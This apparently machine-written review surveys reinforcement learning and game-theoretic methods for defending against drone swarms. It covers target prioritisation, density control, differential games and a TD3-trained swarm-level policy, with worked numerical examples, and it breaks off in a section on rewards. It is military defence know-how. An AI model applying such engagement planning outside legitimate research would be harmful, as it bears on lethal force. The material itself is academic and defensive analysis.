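# Reinforcement Learning for Swarm-Level Defence Against Drone Swarms

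## Drone swarm attacks and what reinforcement learning is asked to decide

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that move and act together. Defending against one means stopping many small aircraft in a short time with a limited number of effectors, such as guns, lasers or interceptor drones. Since the early 2020s researchers have tried to automate parts of this defence with reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Some train a defending swarm to meet an attacking swarm in the air, while others use it only to choose targets for effectors on the ground.

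### What counts as a swarm

The word "swarm" has no settled meaning. NATO's specialists in uncrewed aircraft began work on an official definition in 2021 and soon found that each community wanted a different one. *Defining the Swarm* (2022), by two officers at the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, proposes a minimal definition of a swarm as a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. It deliberately leaves out autonomy, because a defender watching thirty drones approach cannot tell whether they share software, follow thirty pre-set routes or answer to thirty pilots, and has to stop them in any case.

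People who build swarms use the word more narrowly. The trade magazine European Security & Defence describes a swarm as a network whose members constantly exchange position and status, with another drone taking over if the coordinating one is lost and a human mostly supervising. By that standard, some well-known "swarm attacks" did not involve swarms. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* describes the 13 home-made drones that attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 as closer to a loose formation. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb sent 117 quadcopters against Russian air bases in June 2025. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* uses it to illustrate how satellite navigation, some autonomy and a preprogrammed target can make drones far more lethal even when they cannot communicate with each other. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone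 Swarm Vision*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Robert Tollast writes that swarms have appeared "to an extent" in live-fire trials but not on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. On this account, the current state of the art is one operator directing many vehicles.

Research on defence often uses "swarm" in the looser sense. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, simulates an attack by 50 drones that fly pre-computed paths and never react to anything. The results may not carry over to a networked group, which can respond to the defence, for instance by sacrificing a few members to make the defender reveal itself. A defence trained only against drones on fixed routes has had no training against such responses.

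### Saturation

Most air defences date from a time when threats were few and expensive, and designers optimised them for heavy-hitting adversaries such as cruise missiles and fighter aircraft (Demir and Ure, 2022, *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation*). Small drones are also hard to pick out on radars tuned for fast, high-flying jets because they fly slowly, according to *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For each drone, defenders must detect, locate, track and identify it, choose a weapon, fire, check the result and decide whether to fire again, usually within minutes.

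Saturation occurs when drones arrive faster than defenders can complete that chain. If seven drones arrive together and stay within reach for sixty seconds, an effector that needs ten seconds per engagement can deal with only six of them, however good the gunner is.

Even below that limit, launching more drones produces more hits, though the effect is milder. Thomas Withington, an air-defence analyst at RUSI, gave the Associated Press a rule of thumb that 10% get through, reported in ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026). Russian attacks on Ukraine fit this rule. *Drone Saturation*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Russian launches of Shahed attack drones rose from about 130 a week to about 1,100 within six months, and that weekly hits reached about 110, nearly ten times the previous year's average. That is again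 roughly one in ten, which suggests that hits grew about in step with launches, though weekly totals would not show a single night on which the defence collapsed.

Attackers can accept heavy losses because drones are cheap, and even one that is easy to shoot down uses up a shot. CSIS estimates that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000 and a modern interceptor missile up to several hundred thousand dollars. It also reports that Russia has often lost more than 75% of its drones and kept attacking.

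Armed forces are interested in learning methods mainly because people are too slow and too few to manage a defence against drone swarms. Pettyjohn and Campbell urge the Pentagon to buy AI-enabled command and control to shorten the time from detection to engagement. They expect that in a war China would launch large mixed salvos of missiles and drones along with autonomous swarms. On staffing, RUSI cites a 2007 prediction that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, and says that one person can now control 100 drones. Cost is another reason. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) call conventional air defence too expensive for a large-scale answer to Shahed-type drones, and note that people still manually fly the fixed-wing interceptor drones that might replace it.

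### Five attackers and two effectors

A small example shows what a program would have to decide. Two effectors guard a power station, which the defender values at 10 points, and a fuel depot, which the defender values at 2. The defender loses a site's value each time a drone hits it. Of five approaching drones, two will reach the depot in one time step and three will reach the station a step later. For simplicity, each effector can stop one drone per step and never misses. The defender has four shots for five drones, so at least one drone will get through, and the program must decide which.

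If the effectors shoot the nearest drones first, they save the depot, but three drones remain for two effectors at the second step, and one hits the station for a loss of 10. If they protect the most valuable asset first, both fire at station-bound drones, two drones hit the depot for a loss of 4, and one effector has no target at the second step. The best plan assigns one effector to each group at the start. One drone then hits the depot, the effectors stop the last two station-bound drones, and the loss is 2.

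The standard model for problems like this is the Markov decision process, which Demir and Ure write as ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩.

S is the set of states. A state lists everything that affects what happens next: which drones are still flying, where they are, where they are going, and whether each effector is ready. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

A is the set of actions, here one target for each effector.

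T is the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state. With effectors that never miss, there is only one possible next state. If each effector hit eight times in ten, the same two shots would lead to four possible next states, with probabilities 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04.

R is the reward. Palmas sets it to zero unless a drone strikes a protected zone, in which case it is minus the drone's explosive power times the zone's value. In the small example, the rewards are the losses with a minus sign.

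γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t. It looks like a technicality, but it can change which plan wins. Shooting the nearest drones first loses 10 at the second step, which counts as 10γ, while the best plan loses 2 at once. If γ is below 0.2 the worst plan scores best. Palmas uses 0.998, so damage a hundred steps ahead still counts for about 82% of its full weight.

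A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. "Nearest first" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each possible target. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the defender can expect from that state onwards by following it. For the best possible policy the value V obeys an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

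V(s) = max over a of the expected value of [ r + γ·V(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. In the example, with γ close to 1, firing both effectors at depot-bound drones gives an immediate reward of 0, but the next state, three drones against two effectors, is worth −10. Firing both at station-bound drones gives a reward of −4 and a next state worth 0. Firing one at each group gives −2 and then 0, which is the maximum. A program with a good estimate of V therefore does not have to search further ahead at every step, because the estimate already accounts for later rewards.

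### Partial observation and training in simulation

No real defender has the full state, because radars and cameras give noisy readings and don't show where a drone is headed. When the policy must act on such partial observations, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. In the example, the defender would see five drones and have to guess which were bound for the station. Palmas simulates a sensor that adds noise to drone positions, especially those of small drones, and classifies a medium explosive charge correctly only 40% of the time. The attackers' targets are hidden from the policy. To partly compensate, Palmas gives the network several past positions for each drone, from which it can infer the direction of travel.

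The program learns by trial and error in simulation, because its mistakes would otherwise lose real power stations. Palmas ran 32 simulated attacks in parallel, each with newly randomised drones, for a total of 80 million steps. The networks are small by current standards, with two shared layers of 64 units feeding a policy output and a value output. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, compares the results with the value output's predictions and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. It also limits how far one update can change the policy, which keeps training stable.

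This kind of learner needs only samples from the transition rule, not an explicit statement of it. Demir and Ure present this as their main advance over earlier planners, which made hard assumptions about how the attacking swarm would behave. The advantage is real but smaller than it sounds, because researchers still have to decide how the simulated attackers fly, which builds assumptions about the swarm into the training scenarios.

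### Where the learning sits

Researchers have applied learning at three levels, and a result at one of them tells a reader little about the others.

Demir and Ure steer the whole defending swarm with one policy. They argue that a list of every drone's position and speed becomes unmanageable beyond a few hundred drones, so their policy takes in a summary of how each swarm is spread over the map and outputs commands for up to five groups. Each command gives the average and spread of a distribution from which every drone in the group draws its own turn and speed. The policy does not assign particular defenders to particular attackers. An attacker counts as eliminated once it comes within range of a defender, and the policy only has to put enough defenders in the right places.

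Other groups give each drone its own policy. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game*, study defenders who must intercept attackers before they reach a dome-shaped boundary around a protected site. With one attacker and one defender, they can solve the game with geometry. Both should fly straight to the boundary point where the attacker's advantage in arrival time is greatest, and whoever gets there first wins. For games with many drones on each side, different kinds of aircraft and wind, they use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many drones learn in a shared environment. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which a team of pursuers is trained against an evader that also learns. Van Hamersveld and colleagues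 apply learning to a single aircraft. Their network turns camera observations directly into actuator commands, and it has intercepted manoeuvring fixed-wing targets in real flight.

Palmas uses reinforcement learning at the command post, where the policy picks which drone each fixed ground effector should engage. Existing machinery then aims the effectors. Palmas intends the policy's output as advice, a ranked list that a human operator can approve or change. The operator would have very little time to do so in the simulation, where the fastest drones could cross the 200-metre arena in under seven seconds.

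The levels fail in different ways. A defence can send an excellent interceptor after the wrong drone, or rank the drones perfectly and then miss with its effectors.

### How fast the choices multiply

In the small example, each of two effectors can aim at any of five drones, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 joint choices at the first step. With N attackers and M effectors, there are N to the power M joint choices. Palmas's simulation has 50 attackers and four effectors, so there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible assignments at each step and about 39 trillion ways to make two decisions in a row. If 50 defending drones each choose one of 50 attackers, the number of possible assignments has 85 digits.

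None of the methods lists these combinations. For a choice like Palmas's, the network usually outputs 200 scores, 50 for each effector, and each effector picks its target from its own 50. This takes little computation, but nothing forces two effectors to avoid the same drone, so the network has to learn to keep them apart. Palmas also masks out drones that are already down or have already struck, and with this mask the policy learned about ten times faster. Wang and colleagues use a mean-field method, in which each drone's learner replaces the separate actions of its many neighbours with something close to their average. Demir and Ure reduce the action to the number of groups plus four numbers for each of up to five groups. That makes 21 numbers in total, whether the swarm has fifty drones or five hundred, but the policy cannot give an order to any one drone.

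Some arguments for using reinforcement learning overlook that ordinary planning software can handle some very large problems. In the task that operations researchers call weapon-target assignment, each target has a value, each weapon has some probability of destroying each target, and the aim is to minimise the total expected value of the targets that survive. If two shots, each with an 80% chance of success, are fired at a target worth 10, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is sure to solve every large case quickly. Even so, *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that solvers now handle static cases with more than 10,000 targets and weapons. They start from a small set of promising weapon combinations and add a new one only when it would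 improve the plan. For attacks in which new targets keep appearing, the paper's method plans a few stages ahead and replans as the situation changes.

So the case for learning has to rest more on time and uncertainty than on the size of the problem. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) lists what a standard assignment problem leaves out: uncertain target motion, target choices that depend on how the interceptor will fly, and very little time to decide. A trained network does its heavy computation beforehand, so it produces a decision almost at once. That is a plausible advantage, but Palmas compared the learned policy with a hand-written rule and a random policy, not with a solver of the kind Pytlak and colleagues describe.

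## Mathematical theory of steering a swarm's density to meet an attack

In density control, the defender decides what share of the swarm should be in each part of the sky, without matching individual drones to individual attackers. The drones then use random draws to decide which of them go where. Uzun and Üre (2020), in *A Probabilistic Guidance Approach to Swarm-to-Swarm Engagement Problem*, applied this to one swarm meeting another, which they believe nobody had done before. Their paper contains no learning, but Üre later worked with Demir on a learned swarm-level policy (Demir and Ure).

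### Bins, densities and a matrix

Uzun and Üre cut the area into cells, which they call bins. A vector x(k) holds one number per bin, the probability that a given drone is in that bin at time step k, and these numbers add up to 1. With N drones, the expected number in each bin is N times its entry in x. A Markov matrix M governs the movement. Its entry M[i,j] is the probability that a drone now in bin j goes next to bin i. Each column adds up to 1, because every drone has to end up somewhere, and a zero marks an impossible move, for instance into an obstacle. The density then changes by one multiplication per step:

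x(k+1) = M x(k)

In an example with three bins in a row, 20% of the drones in bin 1 stay at each step and 80% move to bin 2. Of the drones in bin 2, 30% stay and 70% move to bin 3, where drones remain. If 60% of the swarm starts in bin 1 and 40% in bin 2, then after one step the density is 0.12 in bin 1, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60 in bin 2, and 0.28 in bin 3.

Each drone carries a copy of M. It works out which bin it is in, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and uses that bin's column to pick its next bin. In the example above, a drone in bin 1 stays there if the number is below 0.2. The drone does not need to know where the others are, and the rule still works if some of them are lost. The designer must choose M so that the density settles into a desired distribution, and Uzun and Üre take their method for doing this from earlier work.

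Under density control, the number of drones that move between bins is random. With 1,000 drones in the example, 400 start in bin 2 and about 280 of them move on, give or take 9. With ten drones, four start there and 2.8 move on average, give or take 0.9, which is a third of that average. Density control therefore suits swarms of hundreds or thousands.

### One-for-one elimination

When drones from both swarms are in the same bin, Uzun and Üre's model removes them one for one. A bin with b defenders and r attackers is left with max(b − r, 0) defenders and max(r − b, 0) attackers.

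Suppose 50 attackers arrive in three bins as (20, 20, 10), the defender has 60 drones, and each defending drone stops one attacker in its own bin. If the defender spreads its drones (30, 30, 0), it clears the first two bins with 20 drones to spare, but all 10 attackers in the third bin get through. If it spreads them (24, 24, 12), matching the attackers' proportions of 40%, 40% and 20%, it stops all 50 attackers with 10 drones to spare. Under this one-for-one rule, any defender with the same proportions as the attackers and at least as many drones stops the whole attack.

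When the two swarms are the same size, the number of surviving attackers is the swarm size multiplied by the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in each bin. For example, fifty defenders spread (25, 25, 0) have shares of 50%, 50% and 0%, which differ from the attackers' shares by 10, 10 and 20 percentage points. Half the sum is 20%, and 20% of 50 is again 10 attackers. The defender therefore reduces the number of survivors by bringing its distribution closer to the attackers'.

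### Choosing where to meet the attack

Earlier density methods steer a swarm towards a fixed distribution, but an attacking swarm's distribution changes at every step, so a defender who steers towards where the attackers are now will arrive late. Uzun and Üre instead pick a line of bins that the attackers have to cross and predict how the attackers will be distributed when they reach it.

They sort the bins into rings by the number of moves to the base, so an attacker from outside must pass through every ring to reach the base. They choose one ring, call its bins boundary bins, and alter the attackers' matrix so that any drone entering a boundary bin stays there. They then run the altered matrix forward until every attacker is in a boundary bin. This gives the projected distribution of the attack on that ring, which is fixed, so the defenders can steer towards it by ordinary methods.

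Suppose 25 attackers are in a left-hand bin just outside the ring and 25 are in a right-hand bin. Of the attackers on the left, 80% go to boundary bin 1 and 20% to bin 2. Of those on the right, 60% go to bin 2 and 40% to bin 3. The projection is 20 attackers in bin 1, 5 + 15 = 20 in bin 2 and 10 in bin 3, the same attack as in the earlier example.

A ring far from the base keeps the fighting away from it but gives the defenders less time to get into position. The algorithm starts at the innermost ring and works outwards. For each ring, it calculates where the defenders will be when the first attacker arrives, then finds the leakage by adding up the attackers in excess of defenders in each bin. It chooses the farthest ring at which leakage stays below the defender's chosen share of the attack, or the innermost ring if none qualifies.

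The paper's main theorem states that no more than this calculated leakage will reach the base. The actual leakage may be lower because defenders who arrive late may still catch attackers behind the ring, and the defender may re-plan after first contact. The theorem assumes that both swarms can make the same moves and that the defenders start between the attackers and the base.

Uzun and Üre used simulations to test the calculated maximum number of attackers that could get in. On a flat 8 × 8 grid with 1,000 drones a side, the maximum was 78. When the defenders held their positions after first contact, 69 attackers got in, and when they re-planned after every round of losses, 13 did. In a three-dimensional grid with 200 drones a side, the maximum was 13, but 21 attackers got in when the defenders held their positions and 7 when they re-planned. These look like single runs, so the exact figures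 matter less than the fact that one result exceeded the calculated maximum.

Uzun and Üre attribute this to the randomness of the attackers' moves. Random scatter can only increase the leakage, because the formula compares average numbers and spare defenders in one bin cannot make up for a shortage in another. If a bin has an average of ten attackers and ten defenders, the formula gives a leakage of zero, but if both numbers vary independently around ten, nearly two attackers get through on average. The bound is better read as an estimate that improves as the swarms grow.

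### The defender has to know the attackers' plan

The result depends on Uzun and Üre's stated assumption that the defender knows the attackers' current distribution and their Markov matrix. Good radar might supply the distribution, but knowing the matrix means knowing the attackers' plan. The matrix is also fixed in advance, so the attackers never respond to the defence.

In the example, a wrong matrix lets attackers through. The defender has placed 60 drones at (24, 24, 12). Suppose that 40% of the left-hand group instead goes to bin 1 and 60% to bin 2, while 20% of the right-hand group goes to bin 2 and 80% to bin 3. The attackers arrive as (10, 20, 20), and 8 get through in bin 3. If all 50 attackers head for bin 2, which both groups can reach, they meet 24 defenders and 26 get through.

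A defender that doesn't know the attackers' matrix can guard against every move they could make, but this takes many more drones. *Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation* (Guan, Shishika and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which matrices of the same kind move both sides between places on a map, but the attacker picks a new matrix at each step after seeing the defender's move. The defender loses if the attackers outnumber it at any key place. In a three-place example, one attacker is at the second place and one at the third. Only one of them could reach the first place, but both could reach the second or the third, so the defender needs (1, 2, 2), or five drones against two. In the running example, up to 25 attackers could arrive in bin 1, 50 in bin 2 and 25 in bin 3, so the defender needs 100 drones. If it knew the matrix, it would need only 50. Guan and colleagues prove that if all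 the attackers can gather at a place that leads to d key places, no defence with fewer than d times their number can be sure of holding. They also prove that an attacker gains nothing by splitting its force.

In this small case, knowing the plan makes the difference between 50 and 100 drones, which is the main reason to bring in learning. Uzun and Üre suggest estimating the matrix from observation. If 20 of the 25 drones leaving a bin turn left, the estimate for that move is 80%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. But a defender sees moves only out of bins the attackers have already visited, while the projection needs the columns for bins they have yet to reach. Those columns have to come from experience of other attacks. Reinforcement learning can provide that experience in simulation, to the extent that the simulated attackers resemble real ones.

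Defenders' movements can also be planned without learning. *Defense Against Adversarial Swarms with Parameter Uncertainty* (2021) does this against a 100-drone swarm whose cooperative strategy the defenders do not fully know, aiming to maximise the protected asset's chance of survival. As the title suggests, the uncertainty is about parameters, which is an easier problem than facing a plan of unknown form.

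### Why exact games stop at a few players

Game theory is the natural tool against an attacker who responds to the defence, and it needs no Markov matrix. In a differential game, both sides move continuously and each does its best against the other. The solution is a value function, which gives the outcome from every possible arrangement of the players. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation with an opponent added. A defender can use the value function to find its best move in any situation, and is then guaranteed at least the outcome the function gives, whatever the attackers do.

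The value is hard to compute. An aircraft flying level at constant speed has two position coordinates and a heading, so each aircraft adds three dimensions. The standard method stores the value at every point of a grid. Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026) point out in *HJ-Gauss* that with 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid, which covers only two such aircraft, already has 10¹² cells. Fifteen aircraft have 45 dimensions and would take 10⁹⁰ cells.

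Approximate solvers can handle more dimensions, but their accuracy for swarms is uncertain. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a ten-dimensional game of two pursuers against one evader as a high-dimensional test. Molu and colleagues replace the grid with random samples, so memory grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and they run a 45-dimensional game. They can check their answers against a grid solution only in two-player games, where the relative error was between 3% and 20%. In the 45-dimensional game, they show that their iteration settles, but their analysis does not guarantee that it settles on the exact solution.

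Exact solutions for many players exist under strong simplifications. *Multiple Pursuer Multiple Evader Differential Games* (Garcia, Casbeer and colleagues, 2019) solves the defence of a straight border by any number of defenders. It assumes that every aircraft can turn instantly, that defenders are faster than attackers, and that each defender keeps its first target. Every aircraft then flies in a straight line, and geometry gives the interception point. If an attacker is 10 km from the border and a defender twice as fast is on the border directly ahead of it, they meet 6.7 km out. The paper then decides which defenders pursue which attackers by comparing the feasible allocations, of which there can be 3.6 million for ten against ten. (When each attacker gets a single defender, the total being optimised is a sum over pairs, so standard assignment software could find the best allocation without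 listing them all.) The result no longer applies once turning takes time or defenders may switch targets.

Most other work splits the game into smaller games. *Geometric Coherence via Weighted Matching for 3D Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games* (2026) cites a proof that coalitions of at most three pursuers are enough in a three-dimensional version, so a planner can solve the small games and then match coalitions to attackers. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) instead repeatedly solves a simpler approximation of the whole game.

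*Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams* (Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras, 2023) gives each team an imaginary coordinator that sees both densities and assigns the same rule to all its own drones. By departing from this solution, the opposing team can gain at most an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the size of the smaller team, even if every one of its drones follows a different rule. Increasing the smaller team from 100 drones to 10,000 therefore cuts this limit by a factor of ten. The difficulty of the problem now grows with the number of bins instead of the number of drones. On Uzun and Üre's 8 × 8 grid, each density has 63 free numbers, so the coordinators' game would have 126 dimensions.

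### Optimal control of large engagements

*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) handles thousands of drones by assuming that the attackers follow a fixed rule instead of choosing their strategy. Each attacker heads for the protected asset, keeps its distance from its neighbours and steers away from nearby defenders. Attackers and defenders can destroy each other, with a probability that falls with distance. The defender knows the rule and these probabilities, and computes flight paths for its whole swarm that maximise the asset's chance of survival.

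Losses make the calculation hard because each one changes which drones are left to influence the others. Walton and colleagues therefore replace random losses with a survival probability for each drone, and compare three ways of using it. Suppose a defender is near five attackers, each with a 10% chance of destroying it per time step. Its survival probability is 59% after one step, 35% after two and 0.5% after ten. In the uncoupled model, the attackers keep avoiding the defender as if it had survived. In the weighted model, its influence shrinks with its survival probability. In the threshold model, its influence disappears when that probability falls below 50%.

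The uncoupled model goes badly wrong. Its best plans use defenders that are almost certainly gone to drive the attackers away from the asset, which Walton and colleagues call ghost herding. They checked the models with 2,066 attackers against 200 defenders, averaging 200 random simulations in which destroyed drones really do drop out. The weighted and threshold models came close to the simulations, while the uncoupled model greatly overestimated the asset's chances. They then asked how many defenders it takes to protect the asset almost certainly from 50 attackers:

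| Model | Attackers have 10% more weapon range | Defenders have 10% more weapon range |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 21 | 21 |
| Weighted | 52 | 37 |
| Threshold | 65 | 30 |

The uncoupled figure does not change when the range advantage switches sides, so it probably has little to do with fighting. The advantage matters in the other two models, but their figures differ by 13 defenders in one case and 7 in the other, and neither model always gives the more cautious figure.

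Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulate a similar fight in which the defenders fly at the centre of the attacking swarm instead of following optimised paths, and the attackers fly around them. With 40 identical drones on each side, the attackers destroy every defender and the asset. Under Uzun and Üre's rule, 40 well-placed defenders would have stopped all 40 attackers. Across many such simulations, the defence changes from failure to success over a fairly narrow range of defender numbers. The number of defenders needed rises in proportion to the number of attackers but more slowly with the attackers' rate of fire, so doubling that rate raises it by about half.

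### From the model to a real engagement

The one-for-one rule doesn't account for misses. Under that rule, the (24, 24, 12) formation stopped all 50 attackers. If each defender instead gets one attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, the formation stops at most 48 on average. Uzun and Üre list random elimination as future work. They also assume the defender knows exactly where the attackers are, while Walton and colleagues assume the defender knows or can estimate the attackers' tactics and weapons.

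This kind of theory is useful for comparing plans under the same assumptions and for finding mistakes in the models, as with ghost herding. It can also show what a defence depends on, such as a match between two distributions or knowledge of the attackers' plan. It cannot give the probability that a particular real defence will hold. Walton and colleagues warn that their defender counts are not force requirements for any real engagement, and Clark and colleagues describe their scaling laws as properties of the models.

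Experiments would only partly close the gap. Tests with small swarms of real drones can check the assumptions about movement, sensing and communication, but Walton and colleagues consider a physical test with thousands of drones impractical at present. They add that a laboratory test in which software declares drones destroyed only repeats the loss rule already in the model. None of these studies takes its loss rule from measured engagements, so a figure such as 37 defenders against 50 attackers has been shown only in the simulation that produced it.

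## Simulations in which one learned policy steers the whole swarm

Uzun and Üre's method needs the attackers' movement matrix, which a defender will rarely have. In 2022, Üre's group at Istanbul Technical University tried reinforcement learning instead. They trained neural networks to command all the defending drones at once by having them fly the swarm against simulated attacks many times. The group published two designs, one that describes a swarm as a few overlapping clusters and one that describes it as densities on a grid. Both are early work, and other researchers have since put similar ideas through harder tests.

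The cluster design comes from Demir and Ure. Once per simulated second, a program condenses the positions of all drones on both sides into 36 numbers. The policy turns those into 21 numbers, which each defending drone uses to compute its own flight command.

### Thirty-six numbers for two swarms

The simulation describes each drone by its two coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. With 100 defenders and 50 attackers, that makes 750 numbers. The list gets shorter whenever a drone drops out, but an ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length. Earlier work dealt with this by summarising the swarm. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Herd a Robotic Swarm to a Target Distribution* (2020), one leader robot drives a swarm towards a chosen distribution. Its policy receives the leader's location and the number of robots in each of four regions, and policies trained with 100 simulated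 robots also worked with 10 real ones. *Learning Robot Swarm Tactics over Complex Adversarial Environment* groups the robots into clusters and reports successful missions with up to 60 robots.

Demir and Ure use a Gaussian mixture model, which treats a swarm as a cloud made of three overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

p(x) = w₁·N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + w₂·N(x; μ₂, Σ₂) + w₃·N(x; μ₃, Σ₃)

Here p(x) is the density of drones at point x, and N is a two-dimensional bell curve centred on μ. The covariance matrix Σ holds four numbers that describe how widely the cluster spreads in each direction and how it tilts. The weight w is the share of the swarm that belongs to the cluster, and the three weights add up to 1. A fitting algorithm searches for the values of μ, Σ and w that make the observed positions most probable.

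Each cluster takes six numbers, two for its centre and four for its covariance matrix. With three clusters per swarm, that makes 18 numbers for each swarm and 36 for both, whether there are fifty drones or five thousand.

The state that Demir and Ure publish leaves out the cluster weights, which seriously limits the policy. Suppose one attack has clusters of 20, 20 and 10 drones, and another has clusters of 10, 20 and 20 with the same centres and spreads. Both produce the same 36 numbers, so the policy must respond to them in the same way. Under Uzun and Üre's one-for-one rule, 50 defenders placed to match the first attack would let 10 drones through in the second. The state also omits the number of attackers, so 500 attackers give the same input as 50 with the same centres and spreads, and the policy cannot tell whether the attackers outnumber the defenders.

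The 36 numbers also leave out speeds and headings. A drone's next position depends on both, so the numbers do not determine what is likely to happen next, and the problem is not strictly a Markov decision process. Demir and Ure mention that LSTM networks, which carry a memory of earlier inputs, gave slightly better results, but that they preferred simpler networks for their speed. The gain may come from the memory letting a network infer the direction of travel, as the past positions do in Palmas's design.

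In *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to herd an attacking swarm away from a protected area. When they withheld the attackers' average velocity, the defenders reacted too early and failed to surround the attackers. An attacking swarm's movement may also reveal its tactics. Walton and colleagues cite work by Peltier and others, who trained a neural network to infer an attacking swarm's characteristics from its trajectories.

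### Twenty-one numbers for all the defenders

The policy outputs 21 numbers. One sets the number of groups, and the other 20 give each of the five possible groups a mean and a variance for its change in speed and for its change in turn rate. If the policy sets the number of groups to three, the numbers for the other two go unused.

Next, the k-means algorithm groups drones that are close together. It places as many centres on the map as the policy specifies, assigns each drone to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its drones, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving.

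Finally, each drone draws its own command at random from its group's distribution. If the mean is a gain of 10 metres per second and the standard deviation is 2, about two thirds of the group speed up by between 8 and 12. After four draws, the standard deviation of their speeds is about 4 metres per second, because the spread from independent draws grows with the square root of their number. A larger variance therefore spreads the group out more. Demir and Ure took the idea from the Vicsek model of flocking, in which each animal turns towards the average heading of its neighbours, with some noise, but in their version the policy sets the average.

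The order of steps in the printed algorithm looks like a problem, because the policy issues its commands before k-means has formed the groups. K-means numbers its groups arbitrarily, so if the policy orders group 1 to speed up and group 2 to hold back, chance may decide which drones do which unless the program fixes the numbering. Demir and Ure describe no rule for this, or for ordering the clusters in the state.

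They also argue that a single controlling drone is a weak point, and that a policy working from an approximate distribution doesn't need constant contact with every drone. Sending the commands would indeed take little communication, since one broadcast of the 21 numbers and the group centres would let each drone find its own group. But the algorithm begins by observing every drone on both sides, and k-means needs every defender's position again at each decision, so something has to collect all of this information once a second.

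Cui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Task-Driven Robotic Swarm Control via Collision Avoidance and Learning Mean-Field Control*, trained a single policy to control the shape of a swarm with no opponent. Without an opponent, the density of a large swarm evolves almost predictably, so they could compute all the commands beforehand and let each drone act on its own position. Ten small quadcopters followed a moving target distribution this way, broadcasting only their own positions and avoiding each other. When there is an attacking swarm, the density is no longer predictable, and a defender who fixes every command in advance cannot react to the attack.

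### Training with TD3

Demir and Ure trained their policy with TD3, short for twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient. The algorithm trains two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For every recorded step, training moves the critic's estimate towards a target:

y = r + γ(1 − d) · min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

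Here a′ is the action that the policy would take in the next state s′, and d is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise. This is the Bellman equation with the actor's action used in place of the best possible action, because no program can try every combination of 21 continuous numbers to find the best one. Training then adjusts the actor towards actions to which the critic gives higher values.

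The older algorithm DDPG has a single critic, which tends to overestimate the value of actions. If ten actions all have a true value of 5 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 6.5 on average. The actor learns to pick such overrated actions, and the error carries over into the critic's next training targets.

TD3 corrects for this by training two critics and using the lower estimate. With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and estimates of 10 and 7, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, rather than the 10 that the higher estimate would give. TD3 also adds a little noise to a′, so that a narrow spike in a critic's estimates has less effect on the target. It updates the actor less often than the critics.

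Training the policy on all the attack scenarios at once made it worse, so Demir and Ure used a curriculum, which starts with an easy task and adds harder ones. In the easiest scenario, the attackers were in the centre of the map and the defence had many drones, already spread in much the same way. They then added three harder attacks one at a time, while reducing the number of defenders to bring it closer to the number of attackers.

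Training took 800,000 steps and six hours on a MacBook Pro with an M1 chip. With 100 drones, one step took 0.025 seconds to simulate, so simulation alone accounts for about five and a half of those hours. The reward reached the highest value the scenarios allow. Palmas used 80 million steps, though on a very different task. One reason for the smaller number here is that TD3 stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly.

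### Three cleared attacks

Demir and Ure used two rewards. The first is given only for eliminating attackers, and is larger the sooner they are eliminated. The second adds a bonus whenever an attacker is within 30 metres of more than one defender, so that the policy learns to outnumber the enemy locally.

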